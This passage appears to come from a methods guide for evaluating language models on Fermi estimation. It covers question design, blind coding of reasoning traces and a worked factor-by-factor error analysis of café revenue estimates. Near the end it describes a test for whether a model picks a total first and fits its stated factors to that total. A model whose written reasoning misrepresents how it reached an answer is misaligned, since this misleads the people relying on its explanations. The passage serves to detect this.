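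2. Write at least two valid decompositions that share few uncertain inputs, such as Routes A and C.

3. Find a reference value for every factor in each formula, preferably from separate sources. Then put these values in and check that each formula gives the known total, allowing for uncertainty in the measurements. If one doesn't, its formula, a reference value or the total needs correcting before any model sees the question.

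4. Use a question that models are unlikely to have seen. The number of piano tuners in Chicago is unsuitable, and so is a market whose size appears in a well-known report. A recent year, an unusual place or a fresh count by hand is better. Asking a second version with one changed fact helps to detect remembered answers.

5. Have two people code each trace independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what the true answer is. They should first see the trace with its numbers hidden and identify only the formula. Otherwise, a plausible total could make them more generous about the steps. They can then record each factor's value and its stated source.

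6. Give the same question to people, with the same information and no chance to look up the answer. If they make the same error as the models, the wording may be misleading or the fact may be widely misunderstood. If only the models make it, their training is a more likely cause. Including people who know the subject, such as café owners, would help to show whether the question is hard for everyone.

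For measuring the correlation between two models' errors, the number of questions matters more than the number of answers to each one. With 15 questions, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.17. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 0.03.

### Replacing one factor at a time

If researchers have a reference value for every factor, they can find which guesses caused an error by replacing one of a model's values with the true one, keeping the others, and recalculating the total. Suppose the true figure is $124.8 million, but one model gets $234 million using Route B and another gets $216 million using Route C. All customers are residents, and both routes give the true figure when every factor is right.

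| Route | Factor | Model's value | True value | Log error | Total with only this factor corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Customers | 500,000 | 480,000 | +0.018 | $225 million |
| B | Visits per week | 1.5 | 1.25 | +0.079 | $195 million |
| B | Spending per visit | $6 | $4 | +0.176 | $156 million |
| C | Shops | 400 | 500 | −0.097 | $270 million |
| C | Customers per day | 250 | 200 | +0.097 | $173 million |
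| C | Days open | 360 | 312 | +0.062 | $187 million |
| C | Spending per visit | $6 | $4 | +0.176 | $144 million |

The log errors add up to +0.273 for Route B and +0.238 for Route C. The error in the price accounts for most of each total, so it is the main shared mistake.

Both models also overestimate the number of visits, by 25 percent in Route B and 15 percent in Route C. The errors come from different factors, so listing the inputs that the formulas share wouldn't reveal them.

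Correcting a wrong value can make the total worse. Route C gives $270 million with the true number of shops, because the model's low count of shops had cancelled its high count of customers. So checking whether a new value brings the total closer to the truth is a bad way to tell if that value is right.

In a formula that only multiplies and divides, the order of corrections doesn't change how much each factor contributes to the log error, but in a sum it does. Suppose a model guesses 20 million weekday visits and 20 million weekend visits, and the true figures are 10 million each. Whichever number the researchers correct first contributes 0.125 to the log error, and the other contributes 0.176. Averaging over both orders gives each 0.151, which is fair here because the two guesses are equally wrong.

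Recalculating the total shows what is wrong with the written formula, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers can put the true value of a factor into the question and ask again. If they specify that a visit costs $4, the model with Route C should answer about $144 million. If it instead raises its estimate to 375 customers a day and answers $216 million again, it probably chose the total first and adjusted the factors to fit. A small change in the other factors would be weaker evidence of this, since lower prices could reasonably attract more customers.

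Outside a test, the true values are usually unknown, but an estimator can recalculate each total with a low and a high value for every factor. If the price could be between $4 and $8, Route B gives $156 million to $312 million, and Route C gives $144 million to $288 million. Both totals vary by a factor of 2 because they depend on the same uncertain price, so a few till receipts would be more useful than a third model's estimate that also assumes $6.
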